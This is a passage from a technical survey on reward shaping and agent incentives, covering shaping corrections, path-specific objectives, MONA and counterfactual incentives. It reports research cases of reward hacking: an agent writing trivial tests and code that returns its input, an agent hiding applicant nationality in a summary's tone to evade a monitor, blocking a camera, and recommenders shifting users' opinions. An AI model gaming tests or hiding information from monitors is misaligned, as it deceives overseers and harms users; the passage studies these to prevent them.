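The agent with the plain bonus reached the goal but took longer than necessary. Taking the bonus back mostly fixed this, although the agent that lost it at the end still took about 15 steps more than the best one. An agent soon learns that a bonus is worthless and stops following it if the bonus is taken back at once, but this may take a long time if the bonus is taken back much later. In the easier setting, where waiting rarely increases the reward, the agent whose normalised bonus was taken back at the end took slightly longer to converge than the one with the plain bonus (1.67 million steps against 1.46 million).

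### Correcting only the choices that the bonus would change

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, is a much harder test. Episodes can last 4,500 steps, and the bonus has its own discount factor of 0.99. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that correcting for this discount can make the amount subtracted at the end of such an episode about 10¹⁹ times the size of an early bonus. They saw subtractions of that size in training. In one run with normalisation and one without, the agent learned to stand still and never scored. Subtracting each bonus one step later avoided these huge subtractions but still did significantly worse than plain random network distillation.

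Fading the bonus out during training also preserves the best policy, because only the task reward remains at the end. An agent trained this way did well at first, but its performance fell as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

All these methods stop the bonus from affecting how actions compare. Forbes and colleagues point out that this is more than necessary, because a bonus can favour one action over another without harm as long as it doesn't make a worse action look better overall. Their method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping, checks at every step whether the bonus would do that, and adjusts it only if so.

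The check uses separate estimates for the task and the bonus. V_E is the task return that the agent expects from its current state under its current policy, and Q_E is the task return it expects if it takes a particular action first. V_I is the total bonus it expects from the current state, and V_I(s′) the total from the next one. The gap between the policy's combined value and the action's is

Ω = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + F + γV_I(s′)).

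The program then adds a correction to the bonus:

- min(0, Ω − ε) if the action is worse for the task than the policy's average (Q_E < V_E), where ε is a tiny positive number;
- max(0, Ω) if the action is at least as good for the task.

Suppose V_E is 10 and V_I is 2, for a combined value of 12. An action with Q_E of 9, a bonus of 3 and γV_I(s′) of 1 has a combined value of 13, so the agent would prefer it even though it is worse for the task. Ω is −1, and the correction reduces the bonus from 3 to just under 2. If the bonus had been 1, the action's combined value would have been 11 and the program would not have changed the bonus.

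This method works even if episodes never end or the bonus depends on later actions, but it needs accurate values. The proof assumes that the values are exact and that training never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would be clearly better. In practice, neural networks estimate the values, and their estimates are poor early in training. If they underestimate an action that is good for the task, the correction can remove the bonus that would have led the agent to try it.

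Forbes and colleagues therefore tried a variant that phases the correction in, from nothing at the start of training to full strength at the end. Over 20 runs per method in Montezuma's Revenge, every version of their method beat fading, with p-values below 0.0001. Only the phased-in variant with a full-sized bonus significantly beat the plain bonus, at p = 0.038. Because they tested three versions, this is modest evidence of an improvement over the plain bonus.

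In an earlier robotics study, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary shaping rewards with potential-based ones for a simulated running humanoid. The potential-based rewards made learning only marginally faster, but they were much less sensitive to scaling and so easier to tune. The theorem partly explains this lower sensitivity, because twice a potential is still a potential, so doubling a potential-based reward can't change which policy is best.

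### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models have the same shortage of rewards. A request to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms takes several tool calls, and many requests take dozens. The usual training method scores only the final result. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and every turn of an attempt gets the same credit:

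credit = (score of the attempt − group average) / group standard deviation.

If every attempt fails, all the credits are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for progress. Each task comes with automatic checks, such as whether the alarm is set to 6:00, and the program reruns them after every turn. Turn t earns c(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), where Φₜ is the fraction of checks that pass after that turn and c is 0.5. A turn that undoes earlier progress loses the reward that progress earned. No checks pass at the start, so the progress rewards for a whole attempt add up to c times the fraction that pass at the end.

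This resembles potential-based shaping, but Ma and colleagues deliberately leave out the condition that the final potential be zero. With that condition, the progress rewards would cancel over each attempt, and a group of failures would again have equal scores. They instead prove a weaker guarantee, that a successful attempt always scores at least 1 more than a failed one, and that the best policies are unchanged if some policy can complete the task with certainty.

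If no policy can succeed every time, a bonus for partial progress may favor a policy that succeeds less often. Suppose success earns 1 point, the bonus is 0.5 times the fraction of checks passed, and a successful attempt passes every check. A policy that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise passes no checks has an expected score of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise passes 80% of the checks passes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86% of them on average, so its expected score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.73.

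Dividing by the group's standard deviation further weakens the link to the theorem. If four attempts all fail but one passes a third of the checks, their scores are 0, 0, 0 and 0.167, and the formula gives the last one a credit of 1.73. Four attempts with three total failures and one complete success score 0, 0, 0 and 1.5, and the success also gets 1.73. Normalisation keeps the order of attempts within a group but loses the size of the differences, and the theorem is about sums of rewards, which depend on that size.

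Ma and colleagues add a second credit for each turn, based on the outcome and the progress still to come, and don't divide this second credit by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve several apps. On the standard test set, the smallest model completed 71.5% of tasks, compared with 66.3% with GRPO. When they added final progress to the attempt's score without the per-turn credit, it completed 65.4%, so the gain came from crediting the turns that made the progress.

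Before-and-after rewards can also go wrong when the agent can influence its starting score. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. The training program reads out the model's answer before and after the model uses this tool, scores each answer 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and rewards the difference. An attempt that goes from wrong to right gets 2, while one that is right both times gets 0. The program normalises these differences within a group of attempts and also applies the result to the reasoning before the tool call, so this term on its own favours reasoning that starts out wrong. A full potential-based scheme would also have penalised that reasoning for the wrong answer, and the two attempts would have received the same total.

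The program also switches the term off when the tool makes the answer worse, leaving the reward for the final answer to discourage the call. The model still averaged 68.1% over 12 benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the next best agent of its kind.

### The length tax

The progress reward in ProCredit doesn't include γ, so it matches the potential-based form only if γ is 1. Ma and colleagues use that value, which is safe because an attempt can't exceed 50 turns. They also tested 0.95 and found that it penalised long attempts, even successful ones.

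They call this the length tax. If the agent inserts a turn that changes nothing, such as looking something up, every later reward arrives one turn later, and the credit of each earlier turn falls by (1 − γ) times the discounted value of those rewards. With γ = 0.95, the discounted value of later rewards falls by 5% for each extra turn. A final reward of 1 adds 0.70 to the first turn's credit in an 8-turn attempt and 0.46 in a 16-turn attempt.

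In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit 92% to 94% of the time, depending on the model's size. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credits for the same attempts with γ at 1, this fell to between 5% and 16%. Models trained with the tax used fewer turns, but their completion rate fell from 71.5% to 68.5% for the smallest model, from 78.2% to 68.2% for the middle one and from 78.7% to 65.1% for the largest. The table gives the middle model's results by difficulty.

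| Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Some designers penalise long answers on purpose, but here the incentive to make shorter attempts was an unintended effect of a setting that many people treat as a technical detail.

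### Reward functions written by language models

Language models now also write reward functions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write them as code for 13 simulated tasks. In DoorKey on the 8 by 8 grid, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time with no added reward, 58.3% with the model's first attempt (an average over ten runs that varied widely) and 100% with a reward function written by people. In another task, where agents cross a gap in a strip of lava, the model's rewards lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%.

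One of the DoorKey functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, much like the bicycle in the previous section, and reached the goal about 5% of the time. With γ at 0.99, as in this study, stepping forward forever would be worth 0.02/0.01 = 2, while MiniGrid, the software behind DoorKey, gives at most 1 for reaching the goal. Wang and colleagues call this "reward flooding". They didn't require the functions to be potential-based, so no theorem ruled out this behavior.

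Their remedy was to train an agent briefly, look for warning signs such as high reward with little success, and ask the language model to revise its code. This raised success in DoorKey to 97.6%. But the prompt for the revisions also listed common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues included the same information in the prompt for the first attempt, revision gave no significant benefit in any of six comparisons, covering three language models and two tasks, after correction for multiple tests. The warning signs can also be misleading. In a task with a corridor of rooms, switching off the check for high reward with little success raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, though over only three runs.

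### Bad judgement and bad bookkeeping

A safer way to use a language model's judgement is to turn it into a potential, as Müller and Kudenko did with comparisons of pictures. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model split a task into subgoals and rate the agent's progress towards the current one. They claim that using these ratings as a potential doesn't change which policy is best. In a test with three states, the best policy stayed the same with potentials up to 20 times as large as the task reward.

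Their formula has a gap, however. It rates both the old state s and the new state s′ against the same subgoal g:

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

Suppose the agent picks up the key and the rating for "get the key" reaches 1. The subgoal then changes to "open the door", for which the same state rates 0.2. The agent has received γ × 1 for arriving in this state, but the next step subtracts only 0.2. The agent keeps the difference, worth 0.8γ at the time of the first step, so it would gain reward if it could get the planner to issue extra easy subgoals. The three-state test couldn't reveal this because its subgoal never changed. Rating the new state against the new subgoal fixes the problem, because the number added on arrival is then the same as the number subtracted on departure.

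So the guarantee holds even when the bonuses are badly chosen, but a small mismatch between the reward the program adds and the reward it takes back can break it by creating a new goal. Action-dependent shaping is less robust, because errors in its value estimates directly affect the correction. Even when the bonuses cancel exactly, the agent may not learn anything, as happened with the agent that stood still in Montezuma's Revenge.

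## Can an agent be trained to ignore one route to reward?

The corrections in the last two sections protect a task reward from whatever a designer adds to it. They don't help when the unwanted incentive is part of the task reward itself, as with the recommender that gets extra clicks by shifting people's opinions. The most reliable correction for the recommender was to score each post as if the user's opinions hadn't changed. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt extend this idea to tasks with many steps.

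### Delicate state

The method first divides the state of the world into two parts. The delicate state, Z, includes things that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs. The robust state, S, is everything else, including things a designer can safely reward or penalize, such as the bandwidth a recommended video uses.

A part of the world can be hard to write a reward for because nobody has an acceptable ranking of its possible states, as with political beliefs, or because designers don't trust their own description of what is good. The law can also be an obstacle, since a trading program that earns reward for moving a market price may be committing market manipulation. If the part in question is the machinery that computes the reward, a penalty for tampering is hard to enforce because the agent may tamper with the penalty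 too.

Leaving the delicate state Z out of the reward function doesn't remove the agent's incentive to influence it. The recommender, for example, is rewarded only for clicks but still has that incentive. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore change how the designer scores each action, so that the agent gains nothing by influencing Z as a way to get reward. The agent may still change Z by accident, so the method is safe only where accidental changes are unlikely to do harm.

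### Scoring an action without one of its effects

For each decision, the designer picks a default action ā. Write Z(ā) for the values that the delicate state would take from then on if the agent took ā. The path-specific objective for an action a is

E[U(a, Z(ā))] − E[U(ā)],

where U(a, Z(ā)) is the total reward if the agent takes a but the delicate state develops as it would have under ā. The second term is the ordinary return of the default action. It is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect the choice. The calculation assumes that the agent will follow its current policy after this decision.

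If the default in the two-post example is post A, which doesn't change opinions, then post A scores 5 − 5 = 0 and post B scores 4 − 5 = −1. The recommender therefore shows A.

The causal influence diagram for a task with several steps shows why the incentive disappears. Each action and both parts of the state, S and Z, affect both parts of the next state, and both parts affect the rewards. Deleting every arrow into Z from an action or from S, starting at the current decision, leaves only one arrow into each later Z, from the Z before it. These arrows lead back to the present value of Z, which the current decision is too late to affect. There is therefore no path from the decision to any later Z, so by the graphical test in the first section there is no instrumental control incentive on later values of Z.

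Deleting only the arrows from the actions would leave an indirect route to Z. A recommender could make some users more loyal, and loyal users would see more posts, which would shift their opinions. That route passes through S, so the arrows from S to Z have to be deleted too.

The designer deletes these arrows only in the model used for scoring, and they remain in the real world. Calculating the return with Z(ā) gives the same answer as calculating the ordinary return in the model without those arrows. An agent that is optimal for the new score is therefore an ordinary optimal agent in that model, and has the incentives that the model's diagram allows. The arrows out of Z are still there, so the agent takes account of the delicate state as it finds it.

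### Three ways to set the default

The designer still needs numbers for Z(ā). Over several steps, experiments alone can't provide them, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three approaches. Suppose a user's interest in cycling is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the recommender could raise it to 0.60 by showing a run of cycling articles. The approaches might then give the following values, which are invented for illustration.

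| Default | Interest used for scoring | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted policy, such as random articles | 0.52 | A simulation of how the user would respond to that policy |
| A rule for natural drift | 0.51 | Knowledge of how interests usually change |
| A frozen value | 0.50 | A record of the present value, and little natural change |

The default policy is the most principled choice, and the other two are rougher substitutes for when a good simulation isn't available. Under all three, the series of cycling articles gets the same score no matter how much it changes the user.

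This holds only if the default value doesn't depend on what the agent does now. If the designer used 0.60, the interest that the agent's own action produces, the score would be the ordinary return and the incentive would be back. An indirect dependence has the same effect. If the designer measured the user's interest after the articles and then applied the drift rule, the score would use 0.61, and the agent would again gain by raising it. In the diagram, either mistake restores a path from the action to Z.

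The default shouldn't follow the agent's current policy either, because the scores would then change whenever the policy did, and the standard proofs that training settles on an optimal policy would no longer apply.

### The ice cream and the river

In a small test environment, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path, next to a river. The agent has three actions.

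| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, task ends | Reward 1, task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, task ends |
| Push the person | Reward 0, person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. Only a penalty of more than 9 would stop it from pushing, so the designer would again have to know how much reward the influence adds.

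If we now treat the person's position as the delicate state and freeze it at its present value, pushing the person and then taking the short path scores 0, because the score is calculated as if the person were still in the way. The long path scores 1, so the agent would take it however valuable the ice cream was.

Pushing the person and then taking the long path also scores 1, one step later. With any discounting, this is worse than going straight to the long path, but without discounting the two plans tie, because the objective removes the incentive to push without penalizing pushing.

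If the person has already fallen in by accident, the frozen value is "in the river", so the short path scores 10 and the agent takes it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested this with an agent that acted at random 10% of the time and so sometimes pushed the person by accident. It averaged a reward of 1.43, compared with 1 for an agent that made no mistakes. They also calculated each agent's reward with a penalty of 11 for every push, which neither had received in training. The agent that sometimes acted at random averaged 0.9. After an accidental push, its total is 10 − 11 = −1 if it takes the short path and 1 − 11 = −10 if it takes the long one.

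The designer has to hold the frozen position fixed throughout the return that scores one decision. Suppose the program instead froze the position afresh at every step and an ordinary learning algorithm added up the rewards. The push would earn 0, but at the next step the program would treat the person as in the river, so the short path would earn 10 and pushing would again be the best plan.

### Ten kinds of user

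A larger test uses a content recommendation simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the data it later receives, for example by changing its users. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's version has 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 separate environments. At each step, a recommender picks articles for 10 users, who click with a probability equal to their interest in that type of article. Each click earns a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more loyal, meaning more likely to return. Seeing an article also slightly increases users' interest in its type. The users' interests are the delicate state. Loyalty counts as robust, since winning it through good service is acceptable.

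Each recommender is a small neural network that learns only from immediate clicks, which gives it no incentive to change users' interests. That incentive comes from a second process, population-based training, which replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best every 10 steps. Recommenders perform better when their users have become more predictable, so this selection favours recommenders that make their users predictable. Krueger and colleagues had found that adding this selection made users' interests drift faster and further.

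Farquhar, Carey and Everitt changed only the scores used for selection, not the learning. They recalculated each score with the users' interests set to a default value, using all three kinds of default. The default policy recommended articles at random, and the drift rule slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite type of article at every step.

Each version ran for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. All three defaults reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts by the end of training, though the default policy did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended, because the correction left that route open. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

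They compared this with context swapping, a remedy that Krueger and colleagues had proposed. It trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that works to change one population of users therefore leaves before the change increases reward, and another learner gets the benefit.

Context swapping had worked well in a simpler test, where an agent plays a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own past self. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next step. An agent with γ at 0 should therefore always defect, but with population-based training the agents often cooperated. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with only 10 learners.

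Swapping recommenders between populations failed in the recommendation simulation, both for Krueger and colleagues and in the later comparison. It slowed learning at first, so users' interests drifted less. But the variety eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders show people the same kind of article more often, which increased drift. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that the learners also return to each copy of the environment after a number of steps, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

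Some drift remained under every method, and even random recommendations caused some, because in this simulation people always become more interested in what they see. Ward, Everitt and colleagues note that path-specific objectives also don't prevent echo chambers, in which people see more and more of what they already agree with. They suggest combining these objectives with other methods, but warn that adding a penalty for changing people's preferences would bring back some of the bad incentives.

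### When influence is the whole job

Blocking a route to reward also blocks the good uses of that route. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games between a signaller and a second player.

In the first game, the signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. The second player sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which benefits it only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Because most signallers are strong, the second player's best policy is to attack only those that retreat. A weak signaller therefore bluffs, because it gets 2 by defending and only 1 by retreating.

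Cutting the arrow from the signaller's action to the second player's decision leaves the signaller with only the reward of 1 for taking the suitable action. A weak signaller then retreats, and the agent trained this way learned the best honest policy.

In the second game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to the other player, who bets on the number. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but 10% of the time it can gain more from a particular wrong bet. All its reward comes through the other player's decision, so with that route cut, every policy scored the same and the agent learned nothing. Training an agent to teach would have the same problem if each lesson were scored as if the pupil had learned nothing, because the agent would have no reason to teach well.

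Sahbane and colleagues used another method, shielding, to get the best honest policy in both games. In shielding, a program checks each new policy for deception and rejects it if it finds any. The check goes through every possible case, which is feasible only because the games are tiny. Shielding also needs a formal definition of deception and a safe policy to start from.

### Judging one step at a time

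Path-specific objectives require the designer to know which part of the world is delicate. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", addresses cases where the designer may not recognise the harmful plan at all. It targets multi-step reward hacks, which are plans that earn a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want and that need at least two steps working together.

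Where an ordinary agent maximises its return, a MONA agent picks the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or a model.

The can-collecting robot from the first section, which never recharges when γ is 0, shows why the second term is needed. If the overseer judges that a charged battery will be worth five more cans and gives recharging an approval of 5, the robot recharges. Approval can guide a myopic agent because later steps don't cancel it. A potential-based term couldn't, because when γ is 0 it reduces to −Φ(s), which is the same for every action.

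Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on the immediate result of its action and on the two rewards for it, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has this incentive on all of them. The proof uses the same graphical test. In the ordinary diagram, a path runs from the action through each later state to the reward at that step. In the MONA diagram, later rewards don't count towards the current decision, so no path through a later state ends in a reward that does.

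Approval does count, so the agent still has an incentive to make its action look good to the overseer. The theorem also assumes that training optimises each step alone, and setting γ to 0 may not be enough to ensure this. Krueger and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent on the dilemma against a past self, with γ at 0 and no selection between agents. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly saw cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, although defecting always earns more in the current step.

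Two further theorems show that a MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval it receives equals the future return of the expert's policy, and is optimal if the approval equals the future return of an optimal policy. Both theorems measure performance by the reward function as written, so if that function favours a hack, approval calculated from its optimal policy would teach the agent the hack one step at a time. An overseer keeps the agent away from the hack by not approving the steps that lead to it.

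### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same rewards. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the first environment, the model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it and then writes code. It earns reward for tests that are valid and correct, and then for code that passes them. The reward doesn't depend on whether the tests cover the problem. The ordinary agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less of the reward used in training but did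 much better on tests that neither agent had seen.

In the second, the model summarises an invented loan application, then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicts the rewarded decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so the best possible average without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent came close to this average, while the ordinary agent exceeded it and hardly ever triggered the monitor.

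The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the finances warmly for a Welsh applicant, who should be accepted according to the data, and raised doubts for an otherwise identical English applicant. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. In one run they accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward instead of a penalty. The ordinary agent still hid nationality, so it can't have learned to do so from the penalty.

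The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead pushes one box in front of the camera and then collects the reward for both.

Here the overseer's approval came from the values of a policy that behaves as intended. With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. Random errors in the approval made it fail more often. Letting the agent plan a few steps ahead compensated for some of these errors, but planning further ahead also made the hack more likely. MONA also reversed the hack in an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

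A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this strategy but didn't keep using it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### What the approval may depend on

The overseer must not base the approval on what actually happens after the action. In one version of the loan test, the approval for a summary depended on whether a frozen copy of the model made the rewarded decision when given that summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. This is the same mistake as letting a default value depend on the agent's action. The summary's real consequences affect the approval, so the agent can again gain reward by influencing later steps.

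Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for an overseer to approve actions, from safer to riskier. In the safest, the overseer judges whether the action would help them complete the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. Overseers can usually recognize a good plan even if they couldn't produce it, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that it is often better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be to the agent. Delegating that prediction, for example to a prediction market, is riskier. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the hack. In the riskiest version, the overseer lets the whole task play out and bases approval on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

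### The price of short sight

A MONA agent learns long plans only if the overseer can understand how each step helps. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first thought was a blunder. An overseer who agreed with them would not have approved the move, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommended better monitoring for the systems of 2025, and MONA for later systems whose hacks people might not be able to detect.

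MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming test, the model could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the stored answers. The designer has to choose steps small enough to judge reliably, which may be difficult when the agent is very capable. A myopic agent can also stumble into a multi-step hack if the first step happens to look good by itself. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, so a shorter horizon doesn't always mean a lower return.

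In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) later recalculated the camera results from the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full training of the neural networks, so these figures confirm the original analysis more than the finding itself.

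Heath also replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to a hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's settings had a single run. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to block a camera, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

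## Why might an agent still influence what it has no incentive to influence?

Path-specific objectives and MONA remove an agent's incentive to influence some part of the world, but the agent may still change it by accident. For example, the recommender in the first section ignored shifts in opinion but still showed an opinion-shifting post because the user enjoyed it most.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the more extreme example of an agent rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. Any influence it has on people is a side effect. The paper uses a broader notion of incentive that includes side effects, and points out that ruling out instrumental control incentives is enough only if accidental influence is usually less harmful than deliberate influence.

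### When is accidental influence harmless?

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a part of the world stable if side effects are unlikely to harm it. Their example of something both delicate and stable is a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the protected part of the world is stable in this sense.

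"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" compares stability to safety in computing, as opposed to security. Requiring people to type a full sentence before software deletes their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while a secret password helps against both. Path-specific objectives suit things that are hard to break by accident but easy to break on purpose.

One counterexample is enough to show that something is unstable. In the recommendation simulation from the previous section, even random articles shifted users' interests. Showing stability is much harder. A delicate state is by definition one that some actions can harm, so it can't be stable under every possible behaviour. A designer has to argue that it will be stable under the behaviour this particular agent will produce. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that stability is an empirical matter and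 comes in degrees. They think stability is plausible for systems that a designer can isolate, such as the code that computes the reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political opinions.

A recommender with no incentive to change users' opinions could still change them. Suppose the content a user finds most interesting, given their present views, would also radicalise them. A recommender that looks only for interesting content would then radicalise the user about as effectively as one that tries to. A trial with random recommendations could easily miss this, because the harm comes from selecting content for reward, which random recommendations don't do.

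### Two swords, then a sword and a mace

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how a correlation like this can make the correction fail. Its example is a mobile game that matches each new player with an opponent and earns money when players buy weapons. A new player who loses to a skilled opponent with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon decided the match, and buy it. The designer doesn't want the matching program to distort how players rank the weapons, so the program has to predict purchases as if the player's ranking had kept its original value.

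Suppose a longsword costs 5 and a flashy sword costs 20 (the prices are invented). The swords are equally good, and the player knows this at the start. Facing an opponent with either sword teaches the player that swords are useful, but facing the flashy one also makes the player overrate it. Without the correction, the program predicts revenue of 5 from the longsword match and 20 from the flashy match, so it picks the flashy one. With the correction, it predicts what the player would buy if they still thought the swords were equal. That player would buy the cheaper sword, so both matches score 5. The correction removes the incentive to pick the flashy match but adds none to pick the longsword match, so the program could still pick either. Armstrong and Gorman remark that corrections of this kind often still allow the bad policy.

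In another version of the example, a flashy mace replaces the flashy sword. The mace is as good as the longsword but requires a different technique, and players learn the technique they see. The choice of opponent therefore changes the ranking and the player's skill together, so the program observes only two of the possible combinations of ranking and skill.

| Player's ranking | Skill learned | Purchase seen | Prediction if ranking drives purchases | Prediction if skill drives purchases |
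|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sword | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mace overrated | Mace | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Original | Mace | Never occurs | 5 | 20 |

The correction needs the last row, which can't be determined from the data because both models fit everything the program has seen. If the program learns that ranking drives purchases, the two matches score 5 each and the correction works. If it learns that skill drives them, the matches score 5 and 20, and the program keeps picking the opponent with the mace, as it would without the correction.

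The problem comes from mutual information, meaning that knowing one variable tells you something about the other. More varied data would help, since a few players will learn to use a mace without overrating it. But those players may be atypical. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace for its looks and never notices how powerful the weapons are. The program would then choose everyone's opponents based on what artists do.

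In a reply to the post, Everitt and colleagues agreed that the agent may still influence a variable that has no control incentive, especially if the variable is statistically dependent on the reward. Their test captures only the agent's instrumental goals, and they had added the word "instrumental" to the incentive's name to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

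In the mace example, the program can distort the ranking without having an incentive to influence it. If skill drives the predictions, no path to the reward runs through the ranking, so the test's result of no incentive is correct. But the program gains 15 by teaching mace skills, so it will look for the opponents who teach them best, and those opponents distort the ranking. The designer could prevent this by also holding skill at its original value, but the program would then have no reason to teach players anything. Each further variable held fixed leaves the program fewer ways to earn reward.

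### Pandas and cats

Koen Holtman, in another reply to the post, described a case where the correction is useful. A recommender chooses five posts in advance, and each post ends with a link to the next. A user follows a link to a cat post with probability 0.5. They follow a link to a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they follow every later link to a panda post.

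| Five posts | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with opinions held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

Five panda posts bring an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, because a user who follows the first link follows them all. If opinions stay fixed, the chance of reaching and following each link is 0.4 times the chance for the one before, so the average is only 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + ..., or about 0.66 clicks. An ordinary recommender therefore shows pandas, while the corrected one shows cats. The corrected recommender gets half as many clicks because it gets no reward for turning the user into a panda lover.

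Holtman therefore claims only that the correction makes the agent put less effort into changing the user than would maximize its reward, and so may suppress a cycle in which each change of opinion sets up the next. The correction can't help if every post in the catalogue changes opinions. It also relies on a good model of each user's original opinions, which is hard to build from one person's clicks. Real recommenders pool data from many users, but pooling makes it harder to distinguish opinions before a post from opinions after it. Training the model on one post per user would avoid this problem, but would leave much less data.

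### What experiments can't show

In the mace example, the missing combination might turn up in some players, but when a task has several steps, the score can depend on a combination that nobody could ever observe. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) identifies the conditions under which this happens.

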